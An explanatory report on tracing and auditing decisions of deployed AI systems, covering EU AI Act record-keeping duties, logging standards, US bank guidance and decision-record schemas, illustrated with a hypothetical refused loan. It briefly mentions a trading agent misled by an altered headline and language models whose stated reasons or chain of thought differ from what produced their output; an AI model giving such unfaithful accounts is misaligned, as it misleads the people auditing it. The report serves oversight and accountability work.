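# Tracing and auditing the decisions of deployed AI systems

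## What it means to trace an AI decision

Tracing an AI decision means using records to work out how a deployed system produced a particular output. Organisations now use AI systems to score loan applicants, draft clinical notes and place orders on financial markets. When an output goes wrong or is challenged, someone has to establish which version of the system was running, who had approved it, what information it had, and why it produced that result.

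Engineers use the term "traceability" for the property that makes tracing a decision possible. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes the definition in ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a software-engineering standard, which is roughly how far someone can establish a relationship between two items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use the term in a sense closer to this report's subject, to mean the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and human decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, asks for more, including an explanation of how the system came to exist and for what purpose.

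Tracing an AI decision involves three different questions. Reconstruction establishes what happened. Replay runs the decision again from its recorded inputs and versions to check whether the output is the same. Explanation establishes why the system produced that output. People often treat these as one question, and can then mistake a good answer to one for an answer to all three.

### How a system arrives at an output

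A scoring model takes a short list of facts about a person, perhaps ten or twenty for a loan, and turns them into one number. In logistic regression, a common method, the model multiplies each fact *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the products and a constant *b*:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

It then converts the total into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of −2.31 gives a 9.0% chance that the applicant will default, and a total of −2.44 gives 8.0%. Training sets the weights to the values that best fit the record of who repaid past loans. Other scoring models replace the sum with hundreds of small decision trees or a neural network. For practical purposes, a trained model still gives the same inputs the same score every time unless someone alters it.

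A language model also runs on weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It usually picks partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Some models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

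The passage that the model continues contains more than the user's question. It usually opens with a prompt template, the standing instructions an organisation has written, and it may include documents retrieved by a search step or results from tools such as a database or a calculator. This is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. According to Azarang, the behaviour of such a system depends on its source code, model version, instructions, retrieval configuration, tool definitions, runtime configuration and environment. Most of these can change while the code stays the same. The configuration bundle is everything besides the weights that shapes an output, and an organisation that wants to trace outputs has to version the whole bundle together.

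Agents, systems in which a model plans and acts through tools over many steps, are harder to trace. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that a step may contribute almost nothing directly to the outcome and still have a large effect by changing what a later step did. The cause can also occur days before the outcome. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical trading agent that reads an altered news headline on Day 1 and stores the belief that a company's outlook is good. The agent buys shares on Day 3 and again on Day 5, and a loss on Day 9 prompts a review. A reviewer who looked only at the Day 5 order would see a purchase that was sensible given the agent's belief, but not where that belief came from.

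A decision can involve more than a model's output. A rule may compare a score with a cut-off, and a member of staff may confirm or override the result. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose an organisation uses it for or in assumptions its designers made. How much the human step matters depends on the system's authority. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes systems that assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. A credit agent that only summarises a file leaves the decision to a reviewer. If the lender lets the same agent refuse the loan, the lender needs far more evidence of how the agent reached its decision, even if the model is identical.

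### Three questions with separate answers

Financial firms have long kept records of automated decisions, and Ren and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the older rules: that someone has written down the logic of a decision, that the system's state is the firm's own book, which staff reconcile daily, and that an approved version does the same thing with the same inputs until somebody deliberately replaces it. Trading agents built on language models violate all three. A conventional scoring model still fits the last assumption well enough, but a language model hosted by an outside company may not, because that company can update it without the user changing anything.

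Reconstructing a decision therefore requires more than a copy of the output. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank assistant that steers a customer towards a mortgage the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was serving that channel at the time, which prompt template and settings were active, who had approved the release, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, engineering logs and email threads. It includes both what *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) calls records *from* a system, which show what it did, and records *about* a system, which show how people built, approved and monitored it. Mahale makes a related distinction between a description and a record. A diagram of a lending system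 shows that a retrieval step feeds documents to a model, but not which documents the model received for one applicant on one day.

A lender could have all of this and still be unable to repeat the decision. Ren and colleagues cite a study of financial agents in which the most capable models were only 50 to 96 percent repeatable on identical inputs. Some small models were almost perfectly repeatable but were right only 20 to 42 percent of the time. An auditor who reruns a decision and gets a different answer needs a record of the model versions and inputs to tell whether chance, a new version or a changed input is responsible. Even complete records may not explain why the system made a decision. Ojewale and colleagues concede that an audit trail, a time-ordered record of events and approvals, provides chronology "but not causal explanation".

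Being able to replay a decision doesn't mean being able to explain it. Han gives the case of a bank that reruns a money-laundering check perfectly and still cannot establish why the system escalated the customer. Two decisions can also have the same output but different mechanisms, as *DNative-Twin* (2026) notes of AI agents, so a matching replay is limited evidence of how the original decision was made. Nor does reproducibility show that a system works well. In one of Han's studies, a system's decisions on real credit applications were perfectly reproducible even though it had lost the ability to tell cases apart. A system that refused every applicant would pass any replay test. Replay also covers only the computation, so it cannot show whether a loan officer opened the file before pressing "confirm".

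A decision can also be explainable when some of its records are missing. In Han's example, a bank might have a faithful explanation of a mortgage refusal, one that names what actually produced the output, but lack the stored system states it would need to rebuild the decision. In a simpler case, anyone with an old-fashioned points table and the applicant's form can work out which answers lost the applicant points, even if nobody logged who signed the refusal or what letter went out.

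Explanations can go out of date, though. In Han's credit experiment, a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by just 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not reproduce the original refusal. Worse, the refreshed model would still produce an explanation, but it would not account for the decision the applicant had received.

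Han groups the evidence into explainability and reproducibility, and treats reconstruction as part of reproducibility. It is useful to keep reconstruction separate because it can still be possible after the model is gone. If a provider retires a model, replay becomes impossible, but records made at the time still show what went in, what came out and who approved it. Explanation is the hardest of the three to secure, partly because the most detailed account available is often the system's own, and the reasons a language model gives can differ from what produced its output. Ren and colleagues therefore treat an agent's rationale as a claim to test.

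### Who asks, and what they need

Cobbe and colleagues take their idea of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens, in which an actor owes an account to a forum that can question the actor and impose consequences. What counts as a good account depends on who receives it, and more information is not always better. For example, a complete technical log would in effect leave an applicant without an answer.

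AI systems commonly involve two actors, a provider and a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the EU AI Act's definitions, defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. One firm can be both. When they are separate, the deployer usually faces the complaint, while the provider knows more about the model's internals.

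| Who asks | What they want to settle | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The person affected | Why the decision went against them, and whether the facts were right | The main reasons in plain words, and the data about them that the system used |
| The operator (the deployer's own staff) | Where the fault lies and which other cases it touched | Versions, settings and intermediate results, searchable across many decisions |
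| An auditor | Whether the decision followed the approved process | Records that neither the system nor its developers can rewrite, in enough detail to test a sample |
| A regulator | Whether the system as a whole meets the rules | Documentation and approvals, and records that allow comparison across decisions and firms |
| A court | Whether this decision was lawful and who answers for it | Evidence of who decided, on what authority, and that nobody has altered the file |

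These needs require the same records at different times. A complaint may arrive within weeks and a court case years later. The legal requirements also take effect at different times. Mahale points out that the AI Act's right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, while its logging duties for systems such as credit scoring start only in December 2027.

### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a lender in the EU rents a language model from an outside provider and has trained its own scoring model. A customer applies for a loan and uploads bank statements. The language model reads the statements and records a monthly income of €2,400, but the true figure is €3,400.

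The scoring model uses the recorded income and the rest of the application to estimate a 9.0% chance of default. This is above the lender's 8% cut-off, so a fixed rule triggers a refusal, which a loan officer confirms. A language model then drafts the letter to the applicant, which gives "short employment history" as the reason.

Four months later the applicant complains. By now the provider may have updated the language model, the lender's engineers may have rewritten the prompt, and the officer has probably handled hundreds of other files. The applicant knows only what the letter said, and has no reason to suspect the income figure. The lender must now answer these questions:

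- Which documents did the language model receive, and at what point did €2,400 enter the file?
- Which versions of the language model, the prompt template, the scoring model and the cut-off rule were in use that day, and who had approved each of them?
- What did the officer see before confirming, and did the officer compare the income with the statements?
- Has anyone changed or deleted any of these records since?
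- If the lender runs the reading step again on the same statements, does the same wrong income come back?
- Does the scoring model still return 9.0% on the inputs it had at the time?
- What would the estimate have been with an income of €3,400, and would the rule still have refused the loan?
- Did the length of the applicant's employment drive the refusal, or did the language model that drafted the letter supply a reason that merely sounded likely?
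- How many other applicants had their income misread in the same way?

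## What the law and standards require to be recorded

The refused loan falls under the EU AI Act, which treats credit assessment as a high-risk use. The lender both trained the scoring model and uses it, so it has the duties of a provider and a deployer. Some of these duties concern documentation, such as design descriptions and test reports, and others concern logs, the records that a system generates automatically as it runs. The Act lists the contents of the documentation in some detail but leaves the contents of the logs almost entirely open.

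### Documentation about the system

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 11* requires a provider to write technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The documentation has to show that the system complies with the Act and give authorities enough information to check. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, and several items bear directly on tracing a decision:

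- the version of the system, how it relates to earlier versions, and the versions of relevant software
- the system's general logic, what it optimises for, and the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- any pre-trained model or tool from another company, and how the provider integrated or modified it
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
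- test logs and test reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible
- relevant changes the provider has made over the system's life

For the refused loan, this documentation should explain why the lender chose an 8% cut-off and how its engineers built the rented language model into the process. The test reports should show whether anyone measured how often the language model misreads an income, and who signed off the result. But Annex IV covers the system in general. It does not expressly require the lender to state which version was running on a given day or what happened to an individual applicant.

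The duty to keep documentation up to date can make past decisions harder to audit. If the lender overwrites its design description after every change, it will have no account of the system that refused the loan. The description of changes helps, but a dated copy of each version is much better evidence.

Smaller firms can supply the same information on a simplified form. In July 2026 the EU extended this option to "small mid-caps". *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes these as firms that are too large for the small-business category but have fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets.

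A provider must keep the system's technical documentation available to authorities for ten years, along with its quality-management documents, the declaration that the system conforms to the Act, and any decisions by outside assessors. Under *Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the ten years run from the day the system goes on the market or into service, not from the day it makes a decision. If a hiring tool enters service in January 2028 and rejects a candidate in December 2036, its provider can discard these documents little more than a year later.

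### Logs from the system

The text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to make the system traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose, and they must capture events relevant to three tasks:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification that its original assessment did not foresee
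- post-market monitoring, in which the provider tracks how the system performs once customers are using it
- the deployer's own monitoring of the system in operation

Remote biometric identification systems are the only type for which specific log fields are required. They identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list does not include the model version or the score that counted as a match. It also requires input data only for matches, so if the system missed a person it should have recognised, the minimum log would not contain the image.

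For every other high-risk system, including credit scoring, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A credit-scoring system exists to assess individuals, so a log that can't show what it did with an individual hardly makes it traceable. A lender could argue that error rates and total refusals are enough, because all three tasks concern monitoring a system, not answering a person who challenges a decision. The first reading is more convincing, partly because even a monitoring team needs the individual cases to find the cause of a rise in refusals. Neither reading specifies whether to store the whole bank statement, only the income the model extracted, or a reference to both.

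Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period. The six-month minimum would cover the applicant who complained after four months, but the logs might be gone by the time of a court case two years later. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires, so the lender's actual retention period will depend largely on that law.

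Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control, which matters when a system includes another company's model. The lender can record the prompt it sent and the answer it received, but it cannot see for itself which version of the model the provider was running. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the lender needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 so that breaches of this duty can lead to a fine.

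### When the duties start

The same regulation postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment in this group. For high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The main reasons the legislators gave were delays in preparing the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise the rules.

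Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender that puts its scoring model into service in November 2027 and doesn't change the design could refuse loans for years without any logging duty under the Act. The amended transitional rule doesn't make clear whether retraining the model on new data counts as a significant change. A lender that relies on the exemption has to prove when the system entered service and that its design has stayed the same, so it needs a reliable version history.

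### What the technical standards add

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. If a provider follows a European standard whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, covers the engineering of logging: what should trigger a log entry, what the entry should contain, and who should have access to it. EN 18229-1, a European standard, connects this engineering to Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, traces the split to a 1991 agreement under which the European and international standards bodies avoid developing the same standard in parallel. The European standard's mapping to the Act creates the legal presumption of conformity, so a lender that followed only the international standard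 would get useful engineering advice but not the presumption.

The 2025 draft of the international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (iTeh Standards), groups the events that trigger logging into three categories. Ordinary operation includes user requests and their outcomes, software errors and unusual inputs. Automated monitoring includes signs of bias, inputs from outside the system's intended domain, and model drift. Human oversight includes triggers from the people supervising the system. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists what the log entries contain, including error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, recovery steps, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The draft includes a sample data structure but does not require a fixed schema.

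Much of this suits a crash better than a wrong decision. The misread income produced no error code, and a check for unusual inputs would not flag such an ordinary figure. The draft defines a software error broadly, as an erroneous result from using software, but a logging component can't label an error that nobody has detected. The trigger for user requests and their outcomes is more likely to preserve the evidence, but it would do so only if the lender applied it to each step inside the process, including the income extraction, as well as to the application and the final refusal.

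According to VDE, EN 18229-1 covers how a provider should use risk management to identify the events worth logging, which events deployers need for their monitoring, and what the instructions for use must contain. It also has special provisions for remote biometric identification. For a credit-scoring system, much of the standard is therefore a method for choosing what to log, and the lender still has to make and justify the choice.

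As of December 2026, providers cannot yet rely on ISO/IEC 24970 or EN 18229-1 for a presumption of conformity. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that EN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, now lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and its European version as a final draft. StandICT.eu's standards repository page, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, still lists the international text as a final draft. For EN 18229-1, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows a draft dated 28 May 2026, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standard as under development.

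An exceptional measure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) can speed up an AI standard by letting it skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. If EN 18229-1 takes this route, providers may have to build their first logging systems to a text with known, uncorrected faults.

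### What US regulators expect of banks

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, the guidance US banks long used to manage model risk. On 17 April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC published with Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

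The new guidance is not enforceable. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) rules out supervisory criticism of a bank for not following the guidance, which the agencies expect to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Examiners therefore can't criticise a bank under the guidance merely because its list of models is thin. However, a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that supervisors can still act on violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

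The guidance covers records only briefly. It states that an effective model inventory contains enough information to understand the risks of the bank's models, and that adequate documentation helps staff track recommendations, responses and exceptions. It does not list fields to record or set a retention period. It recommends that a bank document and justify any adjustments it makes to a vendor's model, and notes that the vendor may not share the code, data or methodology.

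The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to decide on controls for these systems through their own risk management. If the lender in the example were a US bank, the guidance would cover the scoring model but not the language model that drafted the letter or the one whose misreading of the income led to the refusal. It would probably leave out the 8% rule as well, because it excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

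In April the agencies also announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request would collect comments from banks and the public but impose no recording duties, so any specific expectation for these systems would need a further step.

### Open principles or prescribed fields

There are good reasons not to prescribe a list of fields. According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC 24970 draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and what matters can change with users and conditions. A list that legislators wrote for the credit models of 2011 would have included the score but not a prompt template or a retrieved document. Logging also costs money and can slow a system down, and a uniform list would put the same burden on a simple scorecard as on an agent that can move money. The US agencies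 add that a practice effective at one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. The EU accepted a version of this argument in 2026, when it dropped a compulsory template for post-market monitoring plans in favour of a voluntary one that leaves providers room to adapt.

The main argument for prescribed fields is that some omissions are permanent. A lender that records a field it doesn't need wastes some storage and may take on personal data that it must protect, but if it fails to record the model version, it may be unable to determine the version four months later. An organisation that chooses its own fields also has a reason to record little, since the records may be used to challenge its decisions. And a regulator can't easily compare firms that record different things.

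The postponement of the AI Act also supports this side. According to the European Union's amending regulation, the compliance burden is heavier than expected partly because the standards are late. Without standards, firms applying an open-ended rule must guess what will satisfy an authority or pay someone else to do so.

Fixed lists also have weaknesses. Firms may treat the minimum as all they need, and legislators can leave out something as basic as the version, as they did in the list for biometric systems. For decisions about individuals, the best compromise seems to be a short compulsory list of the time, the input or a reference to it, the version of each component, the output, and any human action. These facts matter for both an old-fashioned points table and a language model, so the list is unlikely to date quickly. Other requirements could vary with the system and its risks.

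### From duty to evidence in the loan case

Under either approach, a policy is weak evidence of what happened in a particular case. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often cite an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, but they need a named reviewer with the authority to intervene and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often can't show that these cover the AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

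The table applies the Act's duties to the refused loan, assuming that they already cover the lender's system and that the language model is part of that system. The last column lists evidence that would prove each fact. This evidence is often more than the Act's wording requires, especially for the logs.

| Duty under the AI Act | What the lender should be able to prove | Evidence for the refused loan |
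|---|---|---|
| Write technical documentation and keep it current (Article 11, Annex IV) | How the system worked, why the lender designed it that way, and who tested it | Descriptions of the scoring model, language model, prompt template and 8% rule; signed test reports, including how often the language model misread incomes |
| Keep the documentation for ten years (Article 18) | What the documentation contained on the day of the refusal | A dated copy of every version, not just the latest |
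| Log events automatically (Article 12) | What the system did with this application | The time, a reference to the bank statements, the extracted income of €2,400, the 9.0% estimate, the 8% cut-off, the refusal, and the version of each component |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | That the logs still exist and staff can find them | A retention setting that names this system, and a successful retrieval of this application's logs |
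| Agree on information and access with suppliers (Article 25(4)) | Which language model read the statements | A contract that obliges the provider to identify the version and give notice of changes; the version identifier returned with the answer |
| Assign competent human oversight (Article 26(2)) | That the loan officer had the training and authority to overrule the system | The officer's name, training record and power to override; what the screen displayed; when the officer opened the file and confirmed the refusal |
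| Monitor the system in use (Article 26(5)); a financial institution can meet this duty through its existing governance rules | Whether the lender looked for misread incomes and acted on them | Monitoring reports, the results of a search for similar cases, and any notice to the language model's provider |
| Tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them (Article 26(11)) | That the applicant received this information | A copy of the notice and the date the lender sent it |

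## Recording each decision as it is made

The lender's ordinary software logs probably contain most of the evidence about the refused loan, but it is spread across at least four systems. The scoring model's server logged the 9.0% estimate, and the rule engine, which applies the 8% cut-off, logged a refusal. The monitoring system holds response times and error counts, and an approvals register shows who signed off each version. Each system identifies events in its own way, and often none of them stores the application number.

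An investigator may not be able to match the entries by time alone. If the lender makes 50,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, it averages nearly two per second, so a score logged at 14:03:09 could belong to either of two applicants. The servers' clocks may also differ slightly.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reviews more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and finds that none covers the model's output, the rules, the links between systems and human oversight in a single record, a gap it calls the Fragmented Trace Problem.

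Part of the remedy is to create one identifier when the application arrives and pass it to every component to record in its log. An investigator can then use the identifier to join the entries. The lender also has to decide what to put in each entry, because the identifier can't supply a fact that no component recorded.

### The fields of a decision record

In April 2026 Solozobov proposed the Decision Event Schema, a machine-readable template for a decision record. It is one researcher's design, not a standard, but it is detailed enough to try out on the loan. It has six groups of fields:

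- Decision context: an identifier, the type of decision, what triggered it, and each input with its source and version. For sensitive inputs, a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) can replace the value. This group also identifies the configuration in use.
- Decision logic: the rules that ran, in order and with their versions, or the model's identity, prediction and confidence. If the system combined a model with rules, the record states how. The final output also goes here.
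- Decision boundary: the earlier decisions that fed into this one, the systems that made them, and the systems that will use the result.
- Decision quality indicators: confidence scores, the date when someone last calibrated each component, the share of expected inputs that were present, and any thresholds the decision crossed.
- Human override record: whether a person changed the output, who that was, what the system had proposed, the reason for the change, and how long the person took.
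- Temporal metadata: the time, a sequence number, hashes that make later tampering detectable, and how long to keep the record.

Solozobov pairs each group with a way records lose value over time. For example, a firm may connect new systems without extending its records to them, or overrides may become so routine that nobody reviews them. The boundary group is the most original, since none of the earlier work in the review treats links between systems as a separate requirement. It is also the most useful for the loan, because the mistake happened in one system and the refusal in another. A record of the scoring step alone would show a correct calculation from an income of €2,400.

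Validation software rejects any record that lacks one of ten required fields: the schema version, the decision's identifier and type, the kind of logic, the output, whether an override occurred, the time, the sequence number, the hashes and the record's level of detail. The inputs and the model version are not required, so a record could pass validation and still be almost useless for investigating the refused loan.

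The schema also requires less detail when a person agrees with the system than when they overrule it. If the officer had overruled the refusal, the record would have to identify the officer and give a reason. Because the officer confirmed it, the record of the automated decision doesn't have to mention the officer. It would look the same whether the officer studied the file for ten minutes or never opened it. The lender can fix this by logging the confirmation as a separate human decision and linking it to the automated one. For human decisions, the schema always requires the person's identity and reasons.

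Nobody should edit a record once the software has sealed it with a hash. Later information goes into a new record that refers to the old one. When the lender learns that the income was really €3,400, it should add a correction and leave €2,400 in place, because €2,400 is the figure the scoring model used.

### Formats already in use

Solozobov considers the format in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* the closest existing one. Open Policy Agent is open-source software that checks requests against an organisation's rules. Each log entry contains the input, the result, the rule that the request invoked, the revision of the rules, the time and a decision identifier. It can also contain the values returned to the rules by functions whose output varies, such as a web request, which helps anyone rerunning the decision later. The entry has no dedicated fields for a model's confidence or a human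 override, but it can carry an identifier shared with other systems, so a lender could join it to records of the model and the officer.

The lender could usefully copy how this format handles sensitive data. When an organisation removes or replaces a field such as a password, the entry lists that field, so an auditor can tell a deliberate omission from a fault. But the organisation can also configure the software to drop whole entries, by rule or above a set number per second, and the decision log has no such marker for dropped entries.

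Engineers more often use a format designed for monitoring. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own operation. A span records one operation, with its start and end times, and linked spans form a trace of a whole request. For a call to a language model, the conventions always require only two fields, the kind of operation and the provider. They require the name of the requested model if it is available, and they recommend recording the temperature, the response identifier and the name of the model that answered.

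By default, the software records neither the prompt nor the answer, because both can be large and sensitive. This suits an engineer looking for slow or failing calls, but a lender using the default settings could not show that the model's answer was €2,400, only that it took two seconds. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

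The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August the repository still labelled them as in development and had no official release. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that an earlier revision had renamed the provider field. OpenTelemetry advises developers of existing tools not to switch to new names by default, so two applications at the same lender may use different names for the same fact. If the lender stores the version of the conventions with each entry, an investigator will know which names to search for.

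### What a language model adds

The lender's prompt template might contain little more than an instruction to extract the monthly income from the attached statements. A log of the template and the answer would therefore leave out the statements. The record should include the full prompt that the lender's software assembled for that call, including any earlier messages. If other software first converted the statements from PDF to text, the lender should keep the converted text as well. Otherwise it can't tell whether the conversion lost a payment or the model misread one.

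The same applies to passages that a search step retrieves, such as extracts from the lending policy. The OpenTelemetry conventions call for recording at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document. An identifier is enough only if the lender keeps a fixed copy of the document, since "income-policy" may point to different text four months later.

The record also needs the settings that affect how the software picks each token, such as temperature, and the seed, a number that starts the random selection. OpenTelemetry describes reusing a seed as making the same result more likely, not certain. The record should also include the reason the model stopped, because an answer that reached the length limit may be incomplete.

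For a rented model, the lender should store the name of the model it requested, the name the provider returned, and the identifiers of the request and response. If the provider still has its logs, it can use these identifiers to look for the call. The returned name may not identify the exact version of the model.

Software often repeats a failed call, and the lender should record every attempt. Suppose the language model first refuses to read the statements because they contain personal data. On the second attempt it returns €3,400, but in a format the software can't process. On the third it returns €2,400 in the right format. A log of only the successful call would not show that the model had already produced the correct figure, €3,400.

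### What an agent adds

An agent may make dozens of calls in one task, so its record has to show which step led to which. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating and running an agent, with fields for its name, identifier and version. Other spans cover individual tool calls, and together the spans form a tree. A loan agent's tree might have the whole loan application at the top, with a credit register search, a call to the scoring model and the drafting of a letter below it.

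The record of each tool call should include what the agent sent and what the tool returned. The result matters because the register may have changed by the time anyone investigates. As with prompts, the OpenTelemetry conventions make both fields optional, so a lender has to switch them on.

A trace tree can look complete even when whole branches are missing. Many organisations route their model traffic through a gateway that controls and logs calls to outside providers, but Wang points out that it can't record planning, retrieval or tool use inside the application. Recording those steps requires adding code to the application, which OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes as substantial engineering work for each new framework. The OpenTelemetry project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of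 this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

Memory creates a different gap when every task has its own tree. The trading agent that Ren and colleagues describe formed a mistaken belief on Day 1 and bought shares because of it on Day 5, but the tree for that order would start on Day 5. The order's record therefore needs a link to the memory entry the agent read, and that entry needs a link to the headline behind it. The boundary fields in the Decision Event Schema could hold such links, because they include how a later decision used an earlier one. This would be an adaptation, however, since Solozobov excludes generative systems with open-ended outputs from the schema's scope.

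The record should also show whose authority the agent acted under. An agent that orders a credit report might use the loan officer's login, a shared service account, or permission the applicant gave for one check. The report would be identical in each case, but the agent might not have been entitled to order it. Before the June move, the tool-call fields in the conventions covered the tool, its arguments and its result, but not the person or permission behind the call. The lender would have to add the account, the person who delegated the task, the limits of the permission, and any approval for that step.

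If the agent writes out its reasoning, the lender can store that text too, as evidence of what the agent wrote, but the text may not reflect the actual reasons for the agent's behaviour.

### The record for the refused loan

The refused loan needs four linked records, one for each step whose output the next step or the applicant relied on. The table below uses invented identifiers, times and version numbers, and omits the hashes and sequence numbers.

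| Field | Reading the statements | Score and rule | Officer's decision | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 7041-A | 7041-B | 7041-C | 7041-D |
| Time on 3 March 2026 (UTC) | 14:03:07 | 14:03:09 | 15:26:45 | 15:27:02 |
| Earlier records used | None | 7041-A | 7041-A, 7041-B | 7041-B, 7041-C |
| Input | Three bank statements (references and hashes); full assembled prompt | Income of €2,400; the other application data | Copy of the screen, showing the income, the estimate and the proposed refusal | Full assembled prompt, including the application data and the refusal |
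| Versions and settings | Language model name and response identifier; prompt template 12; temperature 0 | Scoring model 4.2; cut-off rule 7 (refuse above 8%) | Review screen 3 | Language model name and response identifier; prompt template 5; temperature 0.7 |
| Output | Monthly income of €2,400 | 9.0% chance of default; refuse | Refusal confirmed | Letter giving "short employment history" as the reason |
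| Attempts | One | One | Not applicable | One |
| Human action | None | None | Officer 118 opened the file at 15:26:04, opened no statements, and gave "in line with policy" as the reason | None |

With this record, an investigator can compare the statements with the extracted income and find the mistake within minutes. The investigator can also see that the officer took 41 seconds and never opened a statement. Solozobov treats a very short response time as only a partial signal of rubber-stamping, and it would be unfair to conclude much from one case. The evidence would be much stronger if the officer took about 41 seconds on each of hundreds of files.

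The lender can use the recorded versions to look for other affected applicants. It can list every application that used the same language model and prompt template 12, then recheck the incomes against the statements. The record also shows what information the language model had when it wrote "short employment history" in the letter, but not whether the length of employment had much effect on the 9.0% estimate.

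### What it costs to keep everything

Suppose the four records total 60 KB, most of it text from the prompts and statements. At 50,000 decisions a day, the lender would store 3 GB a day, or about 1.1 TB a year. If it kept only 1 KB for each decision, it would store about 18 GB a year.

Even 1.1 TB fits on an ordinary hard drive, so the price of disk space is a poor reason for this lender to discard evidence. But saving a second copy of the scanned statements, at 2 MB per application, would add more than 36 TB a year. The lender can avoid this by referring to the copy it already keeps. It can also store each prompt template once and keep only the parts that vary, as long as it can rebuild the exact prompt. Avoiding duplicates also leaves the lender with less personal data to protect.

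Recording can also slow a system down. Solozobov estimates that full records become impractical above about 100,000 decisions per second, even with the fastest ways of making a log tamper-evident. For the slowest method compared, the estimated limit is 3 to 13 per second. These figures are extrapolations from other systems' benchmarks, not measurements of the schema in use. But the lender's average of nearly two decisions per second is below the lowest estimate.

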